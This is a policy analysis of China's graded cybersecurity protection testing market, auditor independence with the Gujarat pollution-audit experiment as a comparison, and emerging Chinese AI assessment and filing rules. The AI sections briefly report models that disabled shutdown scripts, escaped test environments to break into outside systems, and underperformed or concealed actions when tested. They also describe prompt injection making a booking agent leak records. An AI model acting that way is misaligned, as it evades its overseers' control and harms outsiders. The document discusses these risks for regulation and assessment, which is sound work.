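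## The testing industry and who pays it

An operator that hires a testing body chooses which one, pays its fee and can switch to another the next year. The testing body must report any problems it finds in the system to both the operator and the police.

A tester is independent to the extent that its income does not depend on its verdict. This depends on who selects and pays the tester, who checks its work and who can dismiss it. Under graded protection, the operator selects and pays the tester and can dismiss it, while the police check its work.

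A testing body that is legally separate from a hospital, with no shares in it and no shared staff, can still lose next year's contract by failing the hospital's system. The rules for all testing laboratories in China, which the State Administration for Market Regulation amended in March 2025, require objective and independent work and make laboratories liable for their reports under civil, administrative and criminal law. They do not restrict which laboratory a client chooses.

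### Who may test and what the rules forbid

The police ministry's Third Research Institute certifies the testing bodies. Its November 2024 list had 237 of them, according to Northern Laboratory (2026), a testing and consulting company in the north-eastern city of Shenyang that has applied to list its shares on the Beijing Stock Exchange. The company's January 2026 reply to the exchange's second round of questions reports no additions since that list. North China has 71 of the testing bodies, east China 57 and the north-east only 17. Since July 2019, a national standard, GB/T 36959-2018, has set out the capabilities a testing body must have.

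Testing a system's encryption requires a different licence, from the State Cryptography Administration. Under its 2023 measures, an applicant must have existed for at least two years, have worked in security testing for at least one, and have a management system that keeps its work independent and fair. The number of licensed encryption testers rose from 112 at the end of 2024 to 160 in October 2025. Only 80 companies hold both this licence and the one for grade testing. When Xihua University in Chengdu required both in a single tender, it ruled out two-thirds of the country's grade testers.

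The police ministry's measures on testing bodies forbid them to subcontract a test, pass it on to another firm or act as an agent for one. They also forbid predatory competition that disrupts testing. The authorities give a body that breaks these rules a deadline to correct the violation, and in serious cases they suspend its testing in the meantime and announce the case publicly. The measures also bar testing bodies from selling security products, building clients' systems or steering clients towards particular products. A tester may still tell the hospital that it needs a better firewall.

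It is hard to tell how often the authorities use these powers, because the ministry appears not to publish a count. Northern Laboratory reports that it received no penalty between 2022 and mid-2025, but this could mean either that it tested carefully or that it tested carelessly and nobody checked.

The rules separate testers from builders more strictly than from advisers. The exchange asked Northern Laboratory whether one supplier could properly consult on, develop, supervise and test the same system. The company cited procurement rules that bar a project's designers and testers from building it, and a 2015 finance ministry letter that allows one supplier to do the design, supervision and testing. It concluded that it could do all three as long as it did not also build the system.

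The company's "whole-process" service depends on that reading. In 2022 it won a single contract from a bank in the city of Huludao for design advice, project management and grade tests. If the bank's design had a weakness, the testers would have had to report a mistake by their own colleagues, which gives them a reason to be lenient apart from wanting to keep the client.

### Northern Laboratory's prices and margins

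The company's answers need careful reading because it wants to look profitable to investors and lawful to regulators, and it pays the sponsor, accountants and lawyers who vouched for those answers. Its figures on falling prices are easier to believe because they don't help its case.

Northern Laboratory had revenue of RMB 367 million in 2024, about a third of it from grade tests and risk assessments. That year it issued exactly 2,000 grade test reports, nearly all at Levels 2 and 3.

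| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 reports | 435 | 600 | 604 | 201 |
| Average price, Level 2 (RMB) | 54,900 | 50,300 | 44,200 | 41,000 |
| Level 3 reports | 801 | 1,171 | 1,395 | 524 |
| Average price, Level 3 (RMB) | 62,600 | 57,800 | 55,700 | 44,900 |

The average price of a Level 3 test fell by 28% in about three years. In early 2025 it was only 10% above the price of a Level 2 test, although Level 3 has 56% more general test items. The company did one Level 4 test a year, and these cost less than Level 2 or Level 3 tests because a client had bundled a single Level 4 system with others.

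The company offers two explanations for the fall. Fees vary a great deal between projects, because the testing industry's association recommends a formula that multiplies four factors:

$$F = A \times B_1 \times B_2 \times B_3$$

Here $A$ depends on the number of test items, $B_1$ on the number of servers, $B_2$ on how many of the client's systems are tested together, and $B_3$ on whether the test is a first or a repeat. The company also says it has become more efficient, citing a client whose price per test went from RMB 68,700 in 2022 to RMB 68,000 in 2024. That is a fall of 1%, while the average Level 3 price fell by 11% over the same two years. If that client is typical, most of the fall in the average came from smaller systems, bigger bundles or lower bids for new customers.

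The association is the Zhongguancun alliance that also drafted the guidelines on high-risk findings, and it writes its standards by coordinating the testing bodies. The testing industry therefore has a large say in what a test should cost and which weaknesses should fail a system.

The exchange noted that some of the company's projects had gross margins above 90% and asked why. A gross margin is the share of the price left after direct costs such as the testers' pay and travel. At a 90% margin, a test sold for RMB 44,900 has direct costs of about RMB 4,500.

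Northern Laboratory answered with a table that groups all its testing work, including encryption and software tests, into bands by margin. Projects in the top band, with margins of 85% or more, brought in 27% of testing revenue in 2024 and 32% in the first half of 2025. The table does not list projects above 90% separately, but the top band's revenue and profit imply an average margin of 90% in early 2025, so a good many projects must have exceeded that level. The same calculation for 2022 gives 84%, which is impossible if every project in the band earned at least 85%, so the bands are only approximate.

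The company attributes its margins to skilled work, a full set of licences, standardised procedures and its own software, which includes automated penetration testing. It also says that projects started and finished within the same half-year tend to earn more. Its competitors' testing margins are also high, mostly between 60% and 75%. Little of this is left as profit after spending on sales, management and research. In the first nine months of 2025, Northern Laboratory's net profit excluding one-off items was about 11% of revenue.

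Staff numbers give a better idea of how much work goes into a test. In 2024, an average of 110 people produced 2,537 grade test and risk assessment reports, or 23 each. With 250 working days in a year, that is about 11 days of one person's time per report, down from nearly 13 in 2022. That time has to cover travel, interviews, scanning, writing and any second visit after repairs. It may be ample for a small office system but would be very little for a tertiary hospital with 200 servers.

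A testing body could earn high margins despite falling prices by working more efficiently or by testing less thoroughly, and its accounts would look the same either way.

### First tests and repeat tests

According to the exchange, about 70% of the company's grade test revenue in 2024 came from first-time tests and 30% from repeats. This is surprising because Level 3 operators must take the test every year. The exchange was worried about future sales and asked whether the company depended on new systems being built.

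Northern Laboratory replied that it was winning new clients outside its home region, and that returning clients provided more than 55% of its revenue in its home province, Liaoning, from 2022 to 2024. It classed all its grade testing as work on existing systems, but admitted that it could not clearly tell new systems from existing ones. At a competitor based in the south-west, the share of testing and risk assessment revenue from first-time clients fell from 68% in 2020 to 42% in early 2023, which suggests that testers gain more repeat business as they become established in a region.

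Expansion probably explains much of the ratio, but operators may also be changing testers often, in which case each tester knows that its client can easily leave. Or operators may be taking one test to get a certificate and a contract, then skipping the next. The police could find out which is happening by matching each year's reports to the systems on file.

### What a lenient verdict is worth

Suppose a testing body can let a weakness pass, and that doing so makes the client more likely to return. Leniency pays if

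$$rV > dL$$

where $r$ is the increase in the chance of keeping the client, $V$ is the profit from that client's future tests, $d$ is the chance that the authorities discover the false verdict, and $L$ is the tester's loss if they do.

Based on Northern Laboratory's 2024 figures, a Level 3 test priced at RMB 55,700 earns about RMB 41,000 in gross profit at the company's average testing margin of 74%, or RMB 124,000 over three yearly tests. Assuming leniency raises the chance of keeping the client by 20 percentage points, it is worth about RMB 25,000 in expected gross profit.

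If the fine were RMB 100,000, the maximum in less serious cases, leniency would lose the company money on average only if the chance of discovery exceeded 25%. Suspending its grade tests and risk assessments for a year would cost it roughly RMB 89 million in gross profit, so a chance of discovery of about 1 in 3,600 would be enough. The existing sanctions are therefore strong enough in principle to deter false verdicts, provided that somebody looks for them and testers believe that a suspension could follow.

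### Outside help and the ban on subcontracting

The exchange's first group of questions was about work that Northern Laboratory bought from other firms and had described as non-core and auxiliary. The exchange asked what those words meant, which projects were involved, and whether the purchases were disguised subcontracting.

Northern Laboratory conceded that the industry has no clear definition of non-core work. It said that some of its suppliers helped clients with forms, such as those for grading and filing, and others prepared for tests by mapping the client's network and listing its equipment. The company's own certified testers planned the tests, carried them out on site and wrote the reports.

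Outside firms worked on 45 of the company's 737 grade testing projects in 2024, or 6%. The share was 11% in 2022, when pandemic restrictions kept its staff from travelling, and 3% in 2023. The company explained that government clients tend to approve budgets in the first half of the year and want the work done in the second, so it needs extra staff for a few months. Most of the outside firms had no testing licence, and the company did not require one.

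The share is much larger in some individual projects. In 2024, payments to a supplier with a testing licence made up 75% of the direct cost of a contract to test the systems of China Unicom's Liaoning branch in 14 cities. In 2023, the figure was 66% for a police bureau in a development zone near Shenyang, where the supplier was a construction subsidiary of China Mobile with no testing licence. Northern Laboratory said it had to deal with many separate offices, which made the groundwork expensive.

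Preparatory work can affect the test result. Testers choose which machines to examine from the list of equipment, so a server missing from the list is unlikely to be tested. Northern Laboratory says its own technicians review what the suppliers deliver, but a reviewer who works from the list will not easily notice omissions. The abandoned points system that hackers defaced in 2019 is the sort of system an incomplete list would leave out.

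One purchase went beyond preparation. In 2022, a China Telecom subsidiary helped audit source code at the steelmaker Ansteel by sorting the problems found and classifying the results. The audit was part of a combined contract and was not itself the grade test, so the purchase may have been within the rules. Still, it fits poorly with the company's description of suppliers who only fill in forms and draw up lists.

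The company's sponsor and lawyers concluded that there was no disguised subcontracting. They based this on its purchase records, its suppliers' deliverables and interviews with its managers, and do not report asking the tested clients about who came to do the work.

### How buyers choose a tester

Public tenders show what operators reward. In November 2024, Guangdong's fire and rescue service sought a tester for one Level 3 and one Level 2 system, with a ceiling of RMB 180,000. Price counted for 30 points out of 100, technical quality for 50 and the bidder's credentials for 20. The lowest bid $P_{\min}$ got full marks for price, and a bidder asking $P$ got

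$$30 \times \frac{P_{\min}}{P}$$

If the cheapest bidder asked for RMB 90,000, a rival asking for RMB 150,000 would get 18 points and start 12 behind, a gap larger than the 10 points available for quality assurance. Price also mattered more than the headline weights suggest. The marking bands for the technical part add up to 40 points, not 50, so price decided 30 of the 90 points a bidder could actually earn. The rest went to things like a clear work plan, staff certificates, management system certificates and up to five similar contracts. Bidders earned no points for the accuracy of their earlier tests.

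The winner would help the service file its systems, list the shortfalls and suggest repairs, wait up to a month for the repairs, and then do the official test. It would receive half the fee after preparing the test and the other half after delivering the stamped report. The draft contract does not make payment depend on a pass. If the repairs continued past the end of the contract, the tester could report on the system as it stood and have no further obligations. Until then, it would have to wait for its RMB 90,000, and if the tester itself was more than 15 working days late, the client could cancel, reclaim everything it had paid and charge a 20% penalty. The tester would therefore have reason to find problems early and avoid finding new ones at the end.

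Police forces buy tests as well. For its 2026 projects, the Changning district police in Shanghai offered up to RMB 1.98 million for an estimated 70 reports (25 on security, 25 on encryption and 20 on software), an average of at most about RMB 28,000 each. The police would pay per report delivered, so the supplier would earn nothing extra for spending longer on a difficult system.

The lowest bidder does not always win a tender. Northern Laboratory gave the exchange rival bids for its largest contracts to show that its prices were normal. The list has 18 contracts once two duplicates are removed, and the company was the lowest bidder in nine. In a 2024 tender for Shenyang's municipal systems, it won with a bid of RMB 3.48 million, although the lowest bid was RMB 2.98 million. The company says its technical scores can outweigh a higher price. The list covers only contracts the company won,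 so it leaves out any it lost to a cheaper bidder.

Many bids are very close. Four companies competed for the police bureau contract near Shenyang, with bids between RMB 2.79 million and RMB 2.83 million. Public buyers usually announce a ceiling and bidders know the association's formula, so they can guess each other's prices. On the Huludao contract, which listed prices for each test, Northern Laboratory asked for RMB 80,000 at Level 3 and its two rivals asked for over RMB 95,000.

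### The experiment in Gujarat

This evidence can't show whether testers who depend on their clients give false verdicts, because nobody has publicly repeated a large sample of Chinese grade tests. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors and then rechecked the results (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

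Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, a team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

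The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings unannounced |
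| What accuracy earned | Nothing | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges usually took the repeat readings within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end, they also took repeat readings at some ordinary plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Ordinary auditors had been falsifying their readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, when the true share was 56%.

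The new arrangement reduced this false compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants that did not pay them. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

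Some reports were still false, since 39% of the particle readings in the experiment fell just under the limit, when only 14% should have. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a higher flat fee without rechecks would leave room for bribes, and rechecks would do little while auditors could still attract clients with a reputation for leniency.

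### What carries over to security tests

The Chinese arrangement has the same basic weakness as Gujarat's, since the client chooses and pays the tester and can switch to another. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this can corrupt tests even when the rules allow the authorities to strike testers off, but it does not show that Chinese testers cheat at a similar rate. Gujarat's auditors charged less than the cost of doing the work, whereas Northern Laboratory's prices comfortably cover the work it does, though that work may not be enough.

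The police could look for the Gujarat pattern in the scores on grade test reports from before 2025. If testers were nudging systems over the pass mark, scores would cluster just above 70 and be scarce just below it. Operators who repaired only as much as they needed to would produce the same pattern. Duflo and colleagues needed repeat readings to rule out the equivalent explanation for plants. Still, the police could start with any tester whose clients scored 71 far more often than other testers' clients.

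Repeating a security test is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two honest teams may sample different machines, and the operator may have changed something in between. The second team would have to examine the same machines within days and concentrate on facts that leave little room for judgement, such as default passwords, missing backups and the dates of updates. If a tester were wrong about such facts in one system in ten, 22 rechecks would give a 90% chance of catching it at least once:

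$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 90\%$$

Repeating one test in 20 at full price would add about 5% to what operators spend on testing. It would also leave existing contracts in place, which makes it the easiest part of the Gujarat package to adopt. Whether it would work without the rest of the package is uncertain.

Random assignment would meet more resistance. A team that knows hospital software may be useless in a power station, so the authorities would have to draw from a pool of qualified testers for each field, and the north-east has only 17 testing bodies.

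The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. A Chinese operator whose honest report shows poor results faces an order to fix the problems and perhaps a small fine, so honest testing might change its behaviour less.

### Foreign firms and confidential designs

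Foreign companies in China complain instead that the test may reveal too much. Testers see the system as an administrator would, and their report, which goes to the police, maps its security zones and lists its remaining weaknesses. For a foreign drug company or chip designer, the report is in effect a guide to the network where it keeps its trade secrets. In 2019 the American lawyer Steve Dickinson warned foreign businesses that under the strengthened regime they would have no way to keep information on their Chinese networks from the government.

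A foreign firm cannot use its usual auditor to test systems at Level 3 and above, because the administrative measures of 2007 require testers to be Chinese-owned and to employ only Chinese citizens. Foreign-invested companies may, however, apply to become encryption testers if they also comply with the law on foreign investment. Systems below Level 3 could also need testing. KPMG China's *MLPS 2.0 Insights and Strategies* (2019) explained that under the ministry's draft regulation of 2018, operators would have to test new Level 2 networks before launch, and the police could ask any operator for its test reports.

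The usual reply is that the rules already protect secrets and treat Chinese and foreign operators alike. Testers must keep commercial secrets and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities may use what they learn only to protect cybersecurity, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The test is also narrower than the complaint can suggest. Testers need to check who can open a folder of chip designs and whether the files are encrypted, but they do not need to read the designs.

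This is a fair answer to the claim that the test requires firms to hand over their technology, but it is less convincing on the risk that someone misuses the report. The police ministry writes the rules, its institute certifies the testers, and its local forces receive the reports. A foreign company that suspected a leak would have to complain to some of the same people. There appears to be no well-documented public case of the police passing a test report to a competitor, but a victim would be unlikely to find out how the leak happened.

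Companies can limit the exposure by keeping their most sensitive designs on systems outside China, having testers work on the company's own computers and take no copies away, and repairing the worst weaknesses before the final report goes to the police. They can also choose a tester they trust, but adopting Gujarat's reforms would take away that choice. If the authorities assigned testers at random and sent a second team to repeat some of the tests, testers would probably report more honestly, but more outsiders would see inside companies' networks.

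## How China is beginning to grade AI systems

Even a thorough grade test of a hospital's network shows little about the advice an AI chatbot on that network gives patients. China has a separate procedure for checking what a public AI service produces, and in 2026 its standards committee began drafting a way to grade AI applications by what they might do. People often confuse these three kinds of assessment, partly because the police and the Cyberspace Administration both call their registration procedures *bei'an*, or filing.

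Suppose the hospital opens a public chatbot that answers health questions by calling a commercial model. Under graded protection, the police want to know what would happen if someone broke the servers or stole the conversations. The Cyberspace Administration wants to know whether the chatbot produces forbidden content. The draft standard would have the hospital estimate how likely the chatbot is to cause harm in use and how serious that harm would be, but this is not yet required.

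### Graded protection for the computers underneath

An AI company that runs servers in China counts as a network operator, so it must grade, file and test those servers. The police ministry has begun to consider what else it should ask of such companies. In January 2026, at the Chengdu conference where the first Level 5 operator received its certificate, the ministry released a white paper on graded protection and testing for generative AI. The ministry's graded protection centre and a national engineering research centre wrote it with 30 organisations from government, industry and academia, under the direction of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, according to 马. The white paper surveys the main security risks of generative AI, explores how to apply graded protection to it and recommends further work.

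These aims suggest that the ministry is still preparing rules for AI. 马's account does not specify which object the white paper would grade or which controls it would add. For now, neither the grading standard nor the Basic Requirements has rules specific to AI models, so an operator must decide whether a model's weights belong to the same graded object as the chatbot that uses them.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also keeps graded protection apart from AI safety. In January 2026 it published a draft guide for organisations that use AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. An annex lists securing and testing systems under the ordinary graded protection standards among these organisations' duties, alongside those on personal information, data and encryption. The measures specific to AI are in the main text, and a hospital could pass its grade test without applying any of them to its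 chatbot. They include blocking prompt injection, checking outside tools for known flaws, and planning ways for staff to take over from the AI, return to an earlier version or shut it down in an emergency.

### Failures with no attacker

Wu Jiangxing, the engineer who argued at the Chengdu conference that most AI failures have no attacker, also said the usual remedies would not work. Better training data and better models reduce errors without eliminating them, he said, and human supervisors cannot keep up with the number of AI systems. Attack exercises look for intruders, so they can miss failures that involve none, such as the hospital's chatbot telling a patient to take twice the safe dose.

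Wu cited OpenAI research as mathematical proof that models will inevitably make things up. He probably meant the company's 2025 paper on why language models hallucinate, which reached the more limited conclusion that the statistics of training lead to errors when a model has to answer every question. A model can also decline to answer, so the hospital could reduce the danger by having its chatbot send dosage questions to a pharmacist.

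Wu proposes making AI systems safe through their structure instead of repairing them after each failure, and copying the car industry's system of safety standards and tests. He has spent years developing such a structural approach, so he is partly recommending his own research. The comparison with cars is still useful because a crash test doesn't need an attacker. Testers could likewise put 1,000 ordinary patients' questions to the chatbot and count the dangerous answers, which neither an attack exercise nor a grade test does.

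Some AI failures end in a break-in even though no person ordered an attack. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of models that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. Practice against intruders would have helped the owners of the outside systems prepare.

### Filing a public service

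The filing requirement for generative AI comes from interim measures in force since August 2023. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that they apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service. Research and internal use are exempt. The hospital may have to register a chatbot that is open to the public, but not one that only its doctors use, and an AI company can run its most capable model in-house without filing it.

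A provider with its own model must file it with the national Cyberspace Administration through the local office, while a provider that calls a model another company has filed needs only to register with the local office. Filed services numbered 1,245 at the end of October 2026, up from more than 700 at the end of 2025. In September and October, the national administration added 133 filed services, including three that run on phones, while local offices registered 224 applications. If both continued at that pace, registered applications would outnumber filed services by about May 2027, and most public AI products would then depend on another company's assessment. Live applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so users can find out whose model it is.

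The authorities either accept or reject a filed service, whereas a system under graded protection receives a grade. A chatbot with 100 million users goes through the same filing procedure as one with 10,000.

### What the filing assessment measures

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025, translated by CSET). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medical information.

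Providers must check their training data before and after collecting it, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Assessors then test the model's answers:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
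| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The question bank for this requirement must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

The 90% pass mark looks low, since a model can pass with 100 prohibited or harmful answers out of 1,000. That is less alarming if the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, because ordinary users would then see far fewer. But the standard sets the size and subjects of the question bank, not how hard the questions must be. It also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. If they use the same questions for both, the score will overstate how well the model handles new ones.

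Averaging also allows a model to pass despite failing every question on one risk. The question bank needs only 20 questions on privacy, which is 1% of the minimum total. A model that revealed private information in answer to all 20 would lose about one percentage point and could still pass with 91%. Filing has no equivalent of the grade test's high-risk finding, although a leak of personal information could do more harm than many of the other bad answers combined.

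The tests measure how a model responds to requests on a limited range of subjects. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, although an assessor might count such an answer under "other content prohibited by laws". The tests also count refusals, so they provide little evidence of what a model could do if somebody got around its safeguards.

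Commercial intermediaries prepare filings for companies, and China Briefing reports quotes of RMB 15,000 to 80,000 per filing, similar to the price of a grade test. The market is still small. If all 1,245 filed services had paid the highest price, the total since 2023 would be about RMB 100 million, less than Northern Laboratory alone earned from grade tests and risk assessments in 2024. An intermediary has the same reason as a testing body to please its client, but the authorities can easily make an independent check by putting their own questions to the model. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that cyberspace officials were doing so.

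CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The filing notices give this doubt some support, since only one filed service had a change to its filing information in September and October 2026.

### The draft standard for AI applications

On 15 July 2026 TC260 published a draft national standard that would grade AI applications themselves. Its text asks developers and operators to classify an application by three aspects:

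- the setting, such as finance, health care or education
- the task, which may be generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously
- the application's intelligence, meaning both how capable it is and how independently it acts

They then rate each risk as low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major, based on its likelihood and severity. The highest rating determines the level of the whole application, as it does under graded protection. An appendix lists risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking (including knock-on effects on society), and ethics. Companies must also reassess an application's level over time.

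TC260's guide uses the same five levels. The organisations that build an application and those that run it would each be assessed for their maturity in AI safety, and each would have to be at least as mature as the application's level requires. If the hospital wanted a fourth-level application from a supplier rated at the third level, the supplier would have to improve or the hospital would have to find another supplier. Operators already want a low grade to save money, and this rule would give suppliers a reason to argue for one too.

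It is unclear how long the draft will stay open for comment. Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* give 13 September 2027 as the deadline, and China Briefing takes the 14-month period as a sign that the committee expects a lot of comments. But the year may simply be a typo, because Chinese standards bodies usually allow 60 days for comments, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. If so, the final standard could arrive much sooner than companies expect.

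### Two applications, graded

Two applications illustrate the difference from graded protection. One is the hospital's booking agent. The other is a security agent that 12 engineers at a software company use to find flaws in their products. This agent can write and run attack code, and it has open internet access.

China Briefing does not describe how the draft combines likelihood with severity, so the rule and ratings in this example are made up for illustration. Severity runs from 1 to 5, and the level is one step lower than the severity if the harm is unlikely in a given year.

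| Risk domain | Booking agent | Level | Security agent | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | Hidden instructions in a message make it send out patients' records (4, unlikely) | 3 | It attacks a system outside the company (5, unlikely) | 4 |
| Information | It gives patients wrong appointment times (2, likely) | 2 | It reports a flaw that does not exist (1, likely) | 1 |
| Physical world | It gives an urgent patient a late appointment (3, unlikely) | 2 | Its attack shuts down a factory or clinic (4, unlikely) | 3 |
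| Thinking and knock-on effects | Patients treat it as a doctor (2, unlikely) | 1 | Engineers stop checking its work (2, likely) | 2 |
| Ethics | It serves patients who write in dialect less well (2, likely) | 2 | It probes systems without their owners' consent (2, unlikely) | 1 |
| Whole application | | 3 | | 4 |

Under the older matrix, the booking agent would be at Level 3 if the hospital graded it together with the patient records. The security agent would probably be at Level 2 at most. If somebody destroyed it, the engineers would go back to their old tools. If somebody stole its list of unrepaired flaws, the company and its customers would suffer, but this would count only as harm to individuals and organisations unless those customers included banks or power stations.

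The new method grades the security agent above the booking agent because it counts the harm an agent could do to outsiders even when nobody is attacking it. The company could legitimately lower the grade by running the security agent on a closed network, since this would make outsiders safer. The worst outcome would then be damage to the company's own test machines, and the application might fall to the second level.

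### What the draft gains and what it loses

The draft can account for failures like those Wu described. An agent's abilities and independence both affect its grade. It would be better to rate them separately, because an agent can rate high on one and low on the other. A robot lawnmower acts alone but can do very little, while a chatbot that explains how to sabotage a water plant may be extremely capable but take no action.

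The drawback is that the grade is less certain. The booking agent in the example is at the third level only because a successful prompt injection is rated as unlikely. An assessor who thought it likely would put the agent at the fourth level, and the hospital might then need a different supplier.

Testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose the hospital sends the agent 1,000 messages with hidden instructions, and it resists them all. The usual statistical bound, at 95% confidence, still allows a failure rate of

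$$\frac{3}{1{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

An attacker who sent 1,000 similar messages could then expect up to three successes. Attackers also look for messages the testers did not think of, so the real rate could be higher. Graded protection does not require the hospital to make this estimate.

The rule that the highest result stands adds to the problem as the number of ratings grows. Suppose an application belongs at the second level in all five domains, and an assessor has a 10% chance of rating each domain one level too high. The chance that the whole application ends up too high is

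$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

The figure would be 19% with the older matrix's two ratings, one for information and one for service. So a cautious assessor would over-grade many harmless applications, and companies would learn to look for lenient assessors.

Capability can be hard to measure. A hospital may not know everything its AI agent can do, even though it knows how many patient records it holds. The Governance Framework 3.0 notes that some models deliberately perform worse or conceal what they have done when they detect that they are being tested. A model would be graded too low if it hid an ability or if its testers did not try very hard to find it.

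The older matrix still works better for an ordinary database, because the harm is easy to identify and operators with similar systems will often agree on the grade. That consistency is of little use for the security agent, since careful operators would all agree on a grade that ignores the main danger.

### The Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of its governance framework on 14 September 2026, two months after the draft standard. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote it with specialist institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. They found growing concern in version 2.0 about people abusing openly released models and humans losing control of AI.

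Version 2.0 was also the first edition to include principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The 2026 edition grades risk by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The draft standard uses task instead of scale. A fault in a booking agent at one clinic might delay 30 appointments in a day, whereas the same fault in an agent used at 1,000 clinics would delay 30,000. Under the draft, scale would presumably enter through the estimate of severity, but an assessor who looked at one clinic at a time would miss it. The same committee produced both texts and could easily make them agree before the standard is final.

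The framework also recognises a wider class of victims than the older matrix, which goes no further than China's national security. The framework calls for timely action against risks to the survival and development of humanity. Such a risk would not necessarily receive a higher grade, but a regulator could no longer treat harm outside China as beyond the purpose of grading.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, told state television that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a combination of companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. As in Gujarat,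 regulators would have to repeat the measurements in their spot checks, not just review the reports.

### Which texts bind anyone

Most of the 2026 documents are not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledges that the framework is not compulsory but argues that regulators can still use it to judge a company (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

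| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | In force | Network operators in China, including AI companies |
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China |
| Measures on human-like companion AI | In force since July 2026 | Providers of lasting emotional interaction, such as virtual partners |
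| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force as a recommended standard | Nobody directly, but it supports filing |
| White paper on graded protection for generative AI | Published January 2026 | Nobody |
| Draft standard on grading AI applications | Draft | Nobody |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | Nobody |

The draft standard would probably remain voluntary even when finished, because national standards of this type are recommendations. China Briefing expects regulators to use it as a benchmark for binding laws, as they have done with other recommended standards, and suggests it could later support stricter filing or licensing for the higher levels. TC260 has already invited organisations to help write AI security documents for finance, health care and broadcasting. If a sector regulator adopted one of those documents, a voluntary grade could become a condition of doing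 business in that sector.

Some binding rules already consider size or capability without assigning levels. According to Han Kun, a provider of companion AI must submit a security assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Ethics review rules, in force since March 2026, require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of AI work, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. This requirement is the closest Chinese law comes to grading by capability. But projects already registered or filed under the rules for algorithms or generative AI may skip the expert re-examination if the registration or filing process included an ethics review.

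The authorities cannot currently fine the hospital for failing to grade its booking agent. But if the agent sent patients' records to a stranger, the police could fine the hospital for neglecting its network, and the authorities could fine it up to RMB 50 million or 5% of its annual turnover for mishandling personal information.

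## When a released model changes and its grade must be reopened

A year after the hospital grades its booking agent, the agent may be quite different. The model company may have retrained the model, the IT department may have connected it to the pharmacy, and patients may have found ways to get answers from it that no tester tried. The draft AI standard would have companies reassess an application's level over time, but for now the duty to reopen a grade comes from the graded protection regime.

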